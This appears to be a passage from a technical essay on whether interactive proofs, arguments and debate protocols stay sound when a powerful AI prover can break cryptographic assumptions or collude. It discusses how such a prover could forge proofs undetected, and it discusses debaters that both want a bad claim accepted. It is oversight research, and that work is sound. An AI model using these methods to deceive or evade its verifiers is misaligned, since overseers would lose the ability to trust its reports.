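kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item, gives the expected running time of the first algorithm as 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)). For b = 256 and a hidden constant of 1, this is about 2^152, which is worse than 2^128. Even with that optimistic constant, the new algorithm would win only for curves of more than 65,536 bits. Kanno finds that one step of the third algorithm, a search through combinations, would by itself cost far more on P-256 than the older method. Kanno sees no reason in the paper to change the security estimate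 for P-256, but also notes that nobody has assessed whether other ways of counting could make the approach faster.

Groth16 and KZG need curves with a pairing, which gives attackers a second way to compute logarithms on the curve. They can use the pairing to convert the problem into a logarithm in an ordinary finite field, for which subexponential algorithms have long been practical. In 2016 Kim and Barbulescu improved these algorithms, which lowered the estimated security of BN254, a curve that many Groth16 systems use, from 128 bits to about 100. A computation of 2^100 steps is still very large, but it is less of an obstacle here than it would be for an encryption key, because the prover would have to do it only once per setup.

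### Structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices. ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the results, that leading cryptographers reviewed them, and that the results have no practical consequences for present systems. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, describes the main result as a "galactic" quantum attack on module lattices, meaning it would give an advantage only at absurdly large sizes. An attacker would also need a large quantum computer.

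NIST's standards for encryption and signatures use module lattices because their extra algebraic structure makes keys and hashes shorter. Most lattice-based arguments use them for the same reason. The result therefore concerns the family of arguments that designers had chosen partly because it seemed safe from quantum computers. Soundness theorems that assume Learning with Errors, such as those for some Fiat–Shamir hash functions, can avoid the extra structure, but they then need larger parameters.

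Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, finds the result reassuring because it suggests that the laboratories have examined the standards and that this is the best attack they found. This is some evidence, at least about present models and attacks the laboratories are willing to publish.

### The weaknesses that nobody has published

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), refers to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptographic systems now in use.

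Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies describe them as flaws in the underlying mathematics, not programming errors. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are not publishing their methods, and they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

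The public does not know which algorithms are affected or how much less computation an attack now takes. Valsorda infers from the advisory's list of acceptable algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less confident of this, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys. There is also a rumour that the NSA has known of a weakness in elliptic curves since 2015. Wang suspects it is true, based on the pattern of the agency's past recommendations, but has no direct evidence.

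If Valsorda is right, Groth16 and arguments that use KZG commitments are most at risk, since they commonly use groups of about 2^254 or 2^255 elements. Both rely on curves with pairings, and nobody has said publicly whether the weakness extends to those curves. Hash trees look safer, because the companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and those standards include a signature scheme built only from hash functions. This is only indirect evidence, because hash trees usually rely on collisions being hard to find, while the signature scheme was designed to stay secure even if somebody finds them.

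| Result | Kind | Arguments it touches |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 collisions (2017, 2020) | Practical break | Hash-tree arguments that use SHA-1 |
| SIKE (2022) | Practical break | None |
| HAWK (July 2026) | Practical at the smallest size, still exponential | None |
| Poseidon (July 2026) | Gain of less than ten times | Hash-tree arguments that use Poseidon |
| ETH (October and November 2026) | Asymptotic | None directly |
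| Elliptic-curve preprints (October and November 2026) | Asymptotic | Groth16, KZG |
| Lattice papers (30 November 2026) | Asymptotic, and needs a quantum computer | Lattice-based arguments |
| Undisclosed weaknesses (December 2026) | Not public | Possibly Groth16 and KZG |

Guan and colleagues cite the refutations of ETH and the first elliptic-curve preprint when they question whether it is prudent to oversee powerful AI systems with arguments that rest on unproved assumptions. Those results would not help a prover today, but they show that a hardness assumption experts had believed for decades can be overturned within weeks once AI systems work on it. The undisclosed weaknesses suggest that practical consequences may follow.

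### An unproved premise about codes

Many hash-based systems also relied on a conjecture unrelated to the prover's computing power. In these systems the prover commits to tables that should contain the values of low-degree polynomials. A valid table has n entries, which are the values of a polynomial with k coefficients. The set of all valid tables is a Reed–Solomon code with rate ρ = k/n. The verifier must ensure that each committed table is at least close to a valid one.

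Checking every table separately would take a lot of computation, so the verifier draws a random field element z, combines two tables u and v into u + zv, and checks only the combination. This is sound if combining tables that are far from the code almost always gives another table that is far from it. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues proved in *Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2020) that this holds when the threshold for "far" is any share of the entries up to about 1 − √ρ. They conjectured that it holds for thresholds almost up to 1 − ρ, the greatest possible distance, since some polynomial with k coefficients passes through any k entries of any table.

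The conjecture allowed much shorter proofs. If a table differs from every honest one in a fraction δ of its positions, s random reads all miss the differences with probability (1 − δ)^s. For ρ = 1/4 and a target of 2^-128, the verifier needs 128 reads at the proven distance of 1/2, but only 64 at the conjectured limit of 3/4. Many designers chose their parameters based on the conjecture.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved the conjecture, along with related ones that newer proof systems had assumed. Diamond and Gruen published a refutation in the same month. A small example of what goes wrong near the limit uses tables of 15 numbers modulo 101, where the honest tables are straight lines, so k = 2. If u and v are chosen at random, then for any three of the 15 places there is normally exactly one z for which u + zv has those three points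 on a line. There are 455 ways to choose three places and only 101 values of z, so about 99% of the values make some triple line up. Yet for about 96% of choices of u and v, there is no triple on which both are straight. The combination is then closer to an honest table than u and v jointly are, for almost every z that the verifier might draw.

By the same count, in a realistic system with ρ = 1/4, large tables and a field of 2^128 elements, random tables cause trouble only within about 0.006 of the limit of 3/4. A designer can avoid this counterexample by staying that far below the limit, which takes 66 reads instead of 64. Other counterexamples apply further below the limit. Ben-Sasson, Carmon, Haböck and colleagues showed, also in November 2025, that for some codes the number of bad values of z exceeds any chosen power of n at a fixed distance below the limit. Designers had only a weakened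 conjecture to rely on between the proven distance and the refuted region.

The same paper also proved a better result for distances up to 1 − √ρ, lowering the bound on the number of bad values from roughly n² to roughly n. Ignoring constants, this reduces the error from 2^-88 to 2^-108 for tables of 2^20 entries and a field of 2^128 elements. A system that uses the proven distance and makes twice as many reads doesn't need the conjecture.

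These refutations did not include a forged proof for a deployed system. To exploit a bad z, the prover has to find the polynomial that fits the combined table unusually well. In the small example it can check all 455 triples, but nobody has published an efficient method for solving this decoding problem on a table with a million entries. A bound meant to hold against provers of any power must still cover those that could solve it. Proof systems with parameters from the refuted region therefore lack the statistical soundness that their designers claimed for the underlying interactive oracle proof, even if their hash functions are perfect.

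## What is left when the prover can break the assumption

Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau describe what a verifier can conclude after accepting an argument from a prover that may have found an unpublished attack. In their example, a prover claims to have proved a theorem T and convinces the verifier using commitments that rest on the difficulty of factoring. Whether or not factoring is hard, the verifier then knows that the prover has either a proof of T or "hot results on integer factoring". More generally, if a verifier accepts an argument, then the statement is true, the prover was lucky with the verifier's random choices, or the prover solved the hard problem.

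The verifier can make it as unlikely as it wants that a prover cheats by luck, by choosing a small soundness error. It has no similar control over whether the prover can factor efficiently, and usually has to assume that it can't. The exception is when the theorem T is the claim that the prover has an efficient factoring algorithm, because T is then true if the prover cheats by factoring.

### How much an acceptance is worth

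In Kilian's argument, the prover commits to a long proof string (a PCP) with a hash tree. Chiesa and colleagues bound the chance that a false statement passes by the PCP's soundness error ε, plus the probability that an attacker with far more time than the prover breaks the commitment, plus a small term from the method of proof. For a string of 2^30 entries, that attacker has more than a billion times the prover's time. The second term is necessary because a prover can commit to the false string with the best chance of passing, then try to break the commitment only if the verifier's questions expose that string. If the attempt works with probability p, this strategy succeeds with probability about ε + (1 − ε)p, and it always succeeds if p is 1.

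Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that its prover can open commitments however it likes, and that such a prover would get any claim accepted. A claim that was 50% likely to be true before the check is about 99% likely to be true once the verifier accepts the proof. But if the claim had only one chance in a thousand of being true, there is still a 91% chance that it is false. If a break were impossible and the soundness error were 2^-40, that chance would be less than one in a billion. While a break remains possible, reducing the soundness error to 2^-128 barely changes the 91%.

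More accepted claims don't help either. If the prover gets a thousand claims accepted, there is still a 1% chance that it could have forged all of them.

Breaking the assumption also lets the prover cheat without the risk of being caught. The transcript looks normal, because a hash collision becomes visible only when somebody sees the same entry opened in two ways. Without the break, a prover in a live protocol can cheat only in the way Brassard and colleagues call "daring", by making a move that will almost certainly expose it.

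A broken argument still catches accidental errors, such as a hardware fault during the computation, because a prover that follows the protocol doesn't use its ability to find collisions. If the prover is willing to cheat, the verifier can trust an accepted result only as far as it has reason to think the prover can't cheat successfully.

### What a broken hash function leaves intact

A broken hash function leaves the soundness error of the underlying PCP or interactive oracle proof (IOP) unchanged, but that error applies only while the proof string stays fixed. A prover that can open every entry as either 0 or 1 is not bound to any string, so it can wait for the questions and then choose consistent answers. Micali notes that such a prover can cheat with probability 1.

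One collision may be enough to let the prover open every entry as either 0 or 1, depending on how the tree is built. Chiesa and Yogev show this for the one-message version of Kilian's argument in *Tight Security Bounds for Micali's SNARGs*. Suppose each leaf is the hash of one bit with some padding. A prover that finds a padded 0 and a padded 1 with the same hash can then use this pair at every leaf. If the prover must also include each node's position in the tree in what it hashes, a collision found for one position is useless at the others.

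With these labels, a single collision lets the prover commit to two strings and choose between them after seeing the questions, which at most doubles its chance of success. Similarly, c collisions give it at most 2^c strings to choose from. If the PCP's error is 2^-128, twenty collisions raise the error to at most 2^-108, and the prover needs at least 128 collisions to be sure of success.

Chiesa and Yogev use this observation to prove a better bound for ideal hash functions. For a 256-bit hash, a PCP string of 2^30 bits, and a prover that makes 2^100 hash evaluations, the older analysis bounded the error added by the commitment at about 2^-54. With labels, their theorem lowers this bound to about 2^-122.

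Inverting the hash function (finding an input for a given output) is much more damaging than finding a collision. The prover can send an arbitrary value as the root, learn the questions, and write a string that answers exactly those questions. It then needs a tree over that string with the root it already sent. One success is enough, whatever the PCP's error. Inversion is also much harder. For an ideal 256-bit hash, it takes about 2^256 evaluations, compared with 2^128 for a collision. Collisions in SHA-1 have been known since 2017, but no one has published a practical way to invert it.

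### The price of a forgery

After a total break, such as when the prover knows the secret point z in Groth16 or a KZG commitment, a forgery takes about as much computation as an honest proof. After a partial break, each forgery still takes extra computation, which the verifier can weigh against what a forger would gain.

The 2020 SHA-1 collision took about 2^63 evaluations and cost about $75,000, which gives a rough price per step. At that rate, the 2^38 steps that Anthropic's attack on the signature scheme HAWK needs at the smallest key size would cost a fifth of a cent, while 2^90 steps would cost ten trillion dollars. If a hash collision also took 2^38 steps, 128 of them would cost about 30 cents. A forger who stands to gain a million dollars can afford nearly 2^67 steps, so a claim of that value would be protected if forging it took 2^90 steps but not if it took 2^38.

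It matters whether the forger has to break the assumption only once or again for every false claim. With Groth16, one break is enough for each setup, so the verifier has to compare the cost of that computation with the value of all the claims that anyone will ever prove under that setup. If the verifier chooses a new hash function for each session, the forger has to repeat the computation for each claim.

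The price of the best published attack is also only an upper limit on what a stronger prover would have to pay. Published attacks on a six-round version of the cipher Serpent needed more than 2^90 decryptions, until Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found a practical one. For a 13-round version of another cipher, LEA, the work needed fell from 2^86 steps to less than an hour on a desktop computer. Both are weakened versions that nobody uses, but a verifier relying on the old figures would have been wrong by a factor of billions. The comparison also assumes that the forger pays market prices for computing, which isn't true of a prover that has taken over other people's machines.

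### Breaks that come too late

In a live protocol, breaking the assumption helps the prover only if the prover can do it while the session is running. A factoring algorithm that takes two weeks would therefore not help the prover in one version of the protocol of Brassard and colleagues. Brassard and Crépeau make the same point about an algorithm that needs a few months on a Cray supercomputer.

A verifier can use this by choosing a fresh hash function and setting a deadline. If the hash is 160 bits long and has no known weakness, a prover that computes 10^21 hashes per second needs about 20 minutes to find a collision. Its chance of finding one within ten seconds is about 1 in 29,000. The deadline must leave an honest prover enough time to build its hash tree, which takes about a billion hashes for a string of 2^30 entries. The deadline protects only against moderate improvements in attacks,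 since an attack a thousand times faster would find a collision in little more than a second.

The verifier should fix the statement before it reveals the hash function. Otherwise the prover can look for a collision first, then submit a false claim if it finds one and a true claim if it does not. The verifier would never see a failed attempt. With the statement fixed, a prover whose search fails has to withdraw or risk rejection, and the verifier should count a withdrawal as a failure.

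Chiesa and colleagues also prove their theorem for a setting in which a trusted party publishes the hash function before the prover chooses the statement. The hash function must then withstand all the work anyone has done since its publication. A live session likewise does not protect a system whose setup is years old, because the prover may have computed the secret before the session began.

If a verifier accepted a claim in a live session, the claim remains justified after a later break, provided that the prover could not have carried out the break at the time, which can be hard to establish. Anthropic and OpenAI say they found the undisclosed weaknesses "in recent months" and that the weaknesses have always existed, so others could have found them earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the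 companies will not publish exact discovery timelines. A verifier that used an affected system in the summer of 2026 therefore cannot tell from these announcements whether its session came before the break.

Stored proofs are in a worse position because, once forging is possible, someone who sees a one-message proof for the first time cannot tell from the proof itself whether an honest prover wrote it years ago or a forger wrote it yesterday. A reader who checked the same proof before the break can go on believing the statement. A new reader can do so only with independent evidence that the proof existed before the break, such as dated copies in several archives. A timestamp that relies on the broken hash function would not be enough.

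### Repairs and their costs

Longer keys are the simplest repair if the attack still takes exponential time. For an illustrative PCP with 2^30 bits, Chiesa and Yogev calculate that an argument takes 297 KB if a prover making 2^96 hash evaluations can forge it with probability at most 2^-96. Replacing 96 with 128 in both exponents increases the size to 496 KB, and replacing it with 160 increases it to 746 KB. Hash-based arguments remain practical at these sizes. But Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that longer keys would have removed much of HAWK's appeal, and that its designers withdrew it from the NIST competition. Longer keys are also of little use against polynomial-time attacks. With standard arithmetic, doubling the key length makes Shor's quantum algorithm only about eight times slower. Nor do longer keys repair proofs that people have already stored.

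The verifier can also demand two arguments for the same statement, based on different assumptions, and accept only if both pass. Brassard and colleagues suggest repeating their protocol with a different type of commitment each time. If one type relies on factoring and another on discrete logarithms, a cheating prover needs fast algorithms for both problems.

This pair would have been a poor choice, because Shor's algorithm, which appeared six years later, solves both problems. The benefit of a second argument depends on how likely the second assumption is to fail if the first one does. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If one in five discoveries that break the first also breaks the second, that chance rises to 1%.

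Hash trees and elliptic curves are a better pair, since they have little mathematics in common. According to the companies' joint statement, NIST's post-quantum standards likewise rely on different mathematical principles from the systems with the new weaknesses. But if the hash-based and elliptic-curve arguments both use the Fiat–Shamir transform, a prover that chooses the program may still be able to forge both with attacks like the one from 2025, without solving any hard problem.

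Adding a Groth16 proof of about 200 bytes to a 496 KB hash-based argument hardly changes the total size, but the honest prover has to do the full work of proving twice. Someone also has to check that both systems encode the same statement, because each represents the computation differently.

A more efficient variant puts two different hashes of the same input into every node of a single tree, so a collision must work for both functions at once. The paths are longer, but the prover needs only one string.

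Some combinations of commitment schemes make cheating easier. Brassard and colleagues also describe splitting each bit into random shares and committing to each share with a different scheme. This protects the prover's secret better, because the verifier has to break every scheme to learn the bit. But the prover can cheat by breaking only one scheme, since changing one share changes the bit.

The verifier can avoid commitments by asking for the whole string before it draws its questions. The statistical bound then applies again, against provers of any power. For a string of 2^30 bits, this means receiving 128 MiB, about 270 times as much as the 496 KB argument. Micali explains that this gives up the main advantage of a PCP, because the verifier has to receive the entire string and keep it in order to be sure which bit it is looking at, and the string is longer than an ordinary written proof.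 He adds that handing over the string on a storage device doesn't avoid this problem. Receiving the whole string may still be reasonable for a verifier with plenty of storage and little computing power. If the verifier controls the machine that runs the prover, it can reset the prover instead, which made proving about twice as fast when Guan and colleagues tried it with the proof system Flock.

For computations with shallow circuits or little memory, the verifier can use interactive proofs such as GKR instead. These need more interaction than arguments and usually more work from the verifier. Chen and colleagues construct both statistically sound proofs and arguments for certain computations that consult a human judge or a database. Their arguments need a constant number of rounds, while the number of rounds in their proofs grows with the depth of the circuit.

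Returning to statistical soundness has another drawback if the proof must keep something secret. Brassard and Crépeau explain that an interactive proof for a hard NP problem probably cannot hide the prover's secret from a verifier of unlimited power. The known single-prover proofs of this kind hide it only under a hardness assumption. The assumption then protects the prover instead of the verifier, and the verifier can save the transcript and work on it indefinitely. Breaking the assumption ten years later would reveal the secret but cast no doubt on the statement.

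### What survives against each kind of prover

In the table below, a bounded prover has only conventional computers and cannot solve the relevant hard problem. Colluding provers exchange messages even though the protocol assumes they cannot. In a protocol designed for one prover, they are equivalent to a single prover with their combined computing power.

| Protocol | Bounded prover | Quantum prover | Unlimited prover | Colluding provers |
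|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check or GKR with physical coins | Statistical bound holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| PCP or IOP with whole strings sent in advance | Statistical bound holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Proof with two separated provers | Statistical bound holds | Needs a separate soundness proof if the provers share entanglement | Holds without entanglement | Generally fails |
| Kilian's argument, live, with a fresh hash function | Holds | Holds if the hash function is collapsing | Fails | Holds if their combined power is bounded |
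| Stored hash-based argument using Fiat–Shamir | Holds for an ideal hash function, but attacks exist when the prover chooses the program | Needs smaller errors, and the same caveat applies | Fails | As for one prover |
| Groth16, or an argument using KZG | Holds if nobody kept the setup secret | Fails | Fails | Fails if someone who kept the secret helps |
| Two arguments on different assumptions | Holds if at least one argument is sound | Holds if at least one resists quantum attacks | Fails | As for one prover |

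## When the claim depends on human judgement or another black box

Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts a long contract, where only a lawyer can say whether a passage is sound. The computation splits the contract into passages, asks the lawyer about each one and combines the answers. Ordinary interactive proofs don't work here because the lawyer's judgement, unlike the splitting and combining, cannot be written as a program. The same problem arises when a program consults the web or a database too large to copy.

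Complexity theorists model the lawyer or the database as an oracle, a function that both parties can query but not inspect. A circuit may contain oracle gates, each of which sends the oracle a query and outputs the answer. The statement to be proved then has the form "circuit C outputs y on input x when oracle O answers its queries". If the lawyer overlooks a bad clause, a sound proof will confirm a result that contains that mistake.

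A theorem relativizes if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Chen and colleagues, has proposed as a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is because people are the final judges of whether an AI system behaves well, and a protocol can query a person but cannot treat the person as a known circuit.

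Irving gives several caveats. The rule has no exact definition of a non-relativizing result, and somebody may find a useful exception, which would be welcome because non-relativizing methods are often stronger. The rule does not apply where a formal verifier is available, as with the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues. Satisfying the rule is also necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that both sides can query models the limits of human intuition, but not of the machine's.

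### Why the algebraic protocols fail

At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point. If the formula contains an oracle gate, that polynomial contains the low-degree extension of the oracle's answers, so the verifier needs a value of that extension.

If questions are 100 bits long, the value at a random point generally depends on the answers to all 2^100 questions. The lawyer can judge only clauses, so she can't supply the value at a point that doesn't correspond to one. The prover can state a value, but the verifier has nothing to compare it with.

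The proofs of IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP both fail at this step. Guan and colleagues note that both theorems still hold if the parties can also query a low-degree extension of the oracle. The upper limit on single-prover proofs holds with any oracle, because a program with polynomial memory can still search the tree of all conversations if it can query the oracle too. Single-prover proofs therefore never go beyond PSPACE, but with some oracles they fall short of it.

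In 1988 Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle for which some claims of the form "no solution exists" have no interactive proof. The result seemed at the time to be evidence that such claims have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. Lund and colleagues refuted that the following year with a protocol that uses the written formula instead of treating it as a black box. In 1994 Chang and colleagues showed that limits like the one Fortnow and Sipser found are typical of oracles. If an oracle's answers are random, single-prover proofs cover strictly less than PSPACE with probability 1.

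### Computations that depend on every answer

The obstacle is more fundamental than algebra. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if the lawyer approves all of them. Suppose also that some protocol always lets an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim, and that the verifier asks the lawyer at most 100 questions.

Suppose a contract has exactly one bad passage, in a random place. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program and pretend that the lawyer approved that passage. Until the verifier asks the lawyer about the bad passage, it sees exactly what it would see with a perfect contract. It asks about that passage with probability at most 10%, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least 90%. To reduce the error to 1%, it would have to ask about 990 of the 1,000 passages, so the prover would save it very little work.

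The cheating prover does no more work than an honest one and doesn't need to break a hash function, so requiring only a computationally sound argument instead of a proof does not help.

Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, proved, among other impossibility results, that some t-step computations with a random oracle have no PCP or interactive oracle proof whose verifier runs in substantially less than t steps. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, extended the limit to arguments, including interactive ones that are sound only against efficient provers. They showed that for some t-step computations, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle must grow in proportion to t. They also showed that for some claims with a witness, such as "there is a document of length t that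 the oracle approves throughout", the length of the prover's messages must grow in proportion to t, even if the verifier may ask the oracle many more questions.

The extension to arguments required new ideas because an argument may fail for a few oracles as long as it works for most. Barbara and colleagues had to pair up oracles that differ in one answer and show that the verifier cannot tell the two apart in a large share of the pairs. Like the one in the contract example, their cheating prover runs the honest program with one answer inverted.

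These theorems concern unstructured oracles, and adding structure can remove the obstacle. Barbara and colleagues mention an earlier construction for an oracle that signs its answers. If the lawyer digitally signs every answer, the prover can use an ordinary argument to show that it holds a valid signature for each one, and the verifier doesn't need to ask the lawyer again. The guarantee then depends on the signatures being hard to forge. Signing saves work only for the verifier, since the lawyer still has to read all 1,000 passages. It therefore works better for a database whose publisher can sign each entry once than for a scarce human expert.

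### Two debaters instead of one prover

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two provers argue for opposite answers in front of the verifier. In the contract example, one debater claims that every passage is sound and the other identifies one passage as bad. The lawyer reads only that passage. The cheating strategy above no longer works, because an opponent that has found the bad passage can point to it.

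The same idea works for longer computations, such as a program that takes a million steps and consults the lawyer along the way. One debater states what the program's memory contains halfway through. The opponent says which half contains an error, and the two repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is in dispute, and the verifier can run it with at most one question to the lawyer. The protocol uses only the oracle's ordinary answers, so it works with any oracle.

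Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate with a polynomial-time verifier covers PSPACE, and the theorem relativizes. One debater sets the "for every" variables of a quantified formula, the other sets the "there is" variables, and the verifier evaluates the inner formula once at the end. If that formula contains oracle gates, the verifier queries the oracle on ordinary 0/1 inputs.

Winning this game may require searching an exponentially large tree of moves, so the theorem assumes debaters of unlimited power. Doubly efficient debate, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, limits the honest side's work to a polynomial in the length of the computation, even against an opponent that can do exponentially more work. In the halving protocol above, the honest debater only has to run the program. If the judge's answers vary at random, the doubly efficient protocol also requires that small changes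 in the probabilities of those answers have only a small effect on the outcome.

Two debaters can decide any problem in NEXP, relative to any oracle. This requires that each can question copies of the other that do not know what the rest were asked. Like separated provers, these copies must answer consistently with one fixed account.

Debate offers a weaker kind of soundness than an interactive proof, whose error bound holds against every prover. The bound in debate holds against a dishonest debater only if the opponent is honest and able to expose the errors. If both debaters want a bad contract accepted, the opponent can object to a sound passage, lose, and leave the verifier convinced. Repeating the debate does not reduce this risk, just as more rounds do not help against a prover that can break a hash function.

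Chen and colleagues break the requirement down into proper incentives to debate, equal ability, and the truthfulness of one side. They find the last especially worrying. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had noted that it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any of the models. Two copies of one model have equal abilities, but they are also more likely to share a goal or a blind spot. In a two-prover proof, however, shared goals do no harm as long as the provers cannot communicate.

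### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

An honest debater can lose to an equally capable dishonest one. Suppose N is a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The debater then splits this range into 1,000 parts and claims that none of them contains a divisor.

The opponent can run a test that shows N is composite without revealing a factor. But to win a debate about the 1,000 subclaims, it has to identify a part that contains a divisor, then a smaller part of that one that also contains it, and so on. This amounts to factoring N, which no published method can do for numbers of this size. Guessing would mean choosing correctly among 1,000 parts about 100 times in a row. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the divisor is either, and it made the argument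 with almost no effort.

Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. In this example the opponent could present the test as its own argument, but in other cases it may not have an argument that the judge can follow. Doubly efficient debate does not solve the problem in general, because it covers only computations that the honest debater can run from start to finish. Checking all possible divisors of N would take about 10^300 steps, which is too many for the honest debater to run.

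In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. The prover splits its claim into subclaims as before. The estimator only gives a probability for each subclaim and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. An estimator that knows N is composite but doesn't know where the divisor is could give each of the 1,000 parts a probability of 99.9%. If the prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, it cannot tell which of these estimates to dispute.

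The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but only under a stability assumption, which requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. The argument about N fails this condition. If the subclaims were independent, the probability that 1,000 of them were all true would be 37% at 99.9% each and 99% at 99.999% each. Few judges could tell 99.9% from 99.999%. The protocol may therefore not help with a true claim whose only known argument is this sensitive.

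### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues return to a single prover and put the condition on the computation instead. They call a circuit with ℓ oracle gates ε-robust if changing at most εℓ of the oracle's answers never changes the circuit's output. Changing an answer can also change later queries that depend on it. The definition counts only the answers altered directly, and the new queries receive the oracle's true answers.

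Suppose the contract is acceptable if the lawyer approves more than half of its 1,000 passages, and the lawyer approves 700. Reversing the outcome would take 200 changed answers, so the computation tolerates 199 wrong answers on this contract, or 19.9%. If every passage had to pass and all 1,000 were sound, a single wrong answer would reverse the outcome.

Robustness gets around the impossibility results because a prover can no longer succeed by lying about a single answer. It has to falsify more than a fraction ε of them, and random checks will find some of those. The simplest of the protocols is an argument:

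1. The prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the record.
2. Using Kilian's argument, it shows that it knows a record that matches the root and leads the circuit to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

If the claim is false, any record that leads to the claimed output must contain more than εℓ wrong answers. A verifier that asks 2/ε questions misses all the wrong answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 13.6%. For ε = 0.1, that means 20 questions, and asking 264 lowers the probability below 2^-40, whether the computation consults the oracle ten thousand times or a billion times. The chance that the prover breaks the hash function adds to this probability.

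The protocol cannot use the hash tree if it is to hold against provers of any power. Chen and colleagues instead use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few positions of a long string and rejects if the string is far from every acceptable one. Such a proof normally assumes a fixed string that the verifier can read directly, but here only the prover has the record and could adapt its entries to the verifier's choices.

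If no question depends on an earlier answer, the input determines every question, so the verifier can check the entries it receives. The prover confirms the selected questions with the GKR protocol, and the verifier gets their answers from the oracle. Together, these checks bind the prover to the only correct record of questions and answers.

If later questions do depend on earlier answers, confirming a question requires the answers that led to it. The prover could then justify its entries with any of several records that differ slightly from the true one. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum for each level of questions. Each checksum fits at most one record close to the true one. The verifier starts with the final output and works back one level at a time, with a new proof of proximity for each level, until it reaches questions that depend only on the input.

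The table gives the resources needed for a fixed soundness error, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here n is the input length, D is the circuit depth, and d is the number of levels of questions.

| Computation | Soundness | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed by the input | Statistical | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers | Statistical | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
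| Robust, any questions | Computational | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Computational | 1 | n | Logarithmic |

Statistical soundness takes the verifier more time because of the term εℓD, where ε is the fraction of wrong oracle answers allowed and ℓ is the number of oracle gates. A circuit that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can reduce this term by choosing a smaller ε and asking the oracle more questions. With a million oracle gates, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers εℓ from 100,000 to 1,000, but the number of questions grows with 1/ε, which rises from 10 to 1,000. The extra questions are worth asking if the oracle is a fast database, but not if a lawyer has to answer them.

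The protocol in the last row needs no robustness, because a prover cannot change only one value of a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks the prover for the value of each polynomial there, and asks the oracle one question to check that the two values match. Soundness depends on the hardness of a lattice problem.

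However, the oracle must be able to answer at arbitrary points of the field. The owner of a database can compute these values, though for an ordinary table computing each one may require reading every entry. The verifier also has to trust the owner to compute them correctly. A person cannot answer such questions. Chen and colleagues regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

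### Resetting the prover instead of hashing

The argument in the third row is fast but only computationally sound, and the statistical proofs are slow. Guan and colleagues combine speed with statistical soundness for robust computations by rewinding the prover before each question, as described earlier. The saved state replaces the hash-tree root because it determines the answer the prover would give for every position in its string.

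The prover uses an error-correcting code to encode all the oracle's answers and the value of every gate in the circuit. It then proves that the encoded computation leads to the claimed output. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε oracle gates at random, recovers the question and answer for each from the encoding, and checks them with the oracle.

A false claim can pass in three ways. The proof about the encoded computation fails with probability at most 1/12, the recovery of the entries fails with probability at most 1/12, and the random sample misses every wrong answer with probability at most 1/6. The total error is therefore at most 1/3. The verifier reduces this error by resetting the prover to its initial state and repeating the check with fresh coins, and 26 runs bring it below 2^-40.

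The bound holds against a prover of unlimited power, as long as the verifier can reset it. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the circuit's size, unless ε is extremely small. The verifier has to read the circuit once in advance. After that, its time for each input depends almost entirely on ε and the lengths of the input and output.

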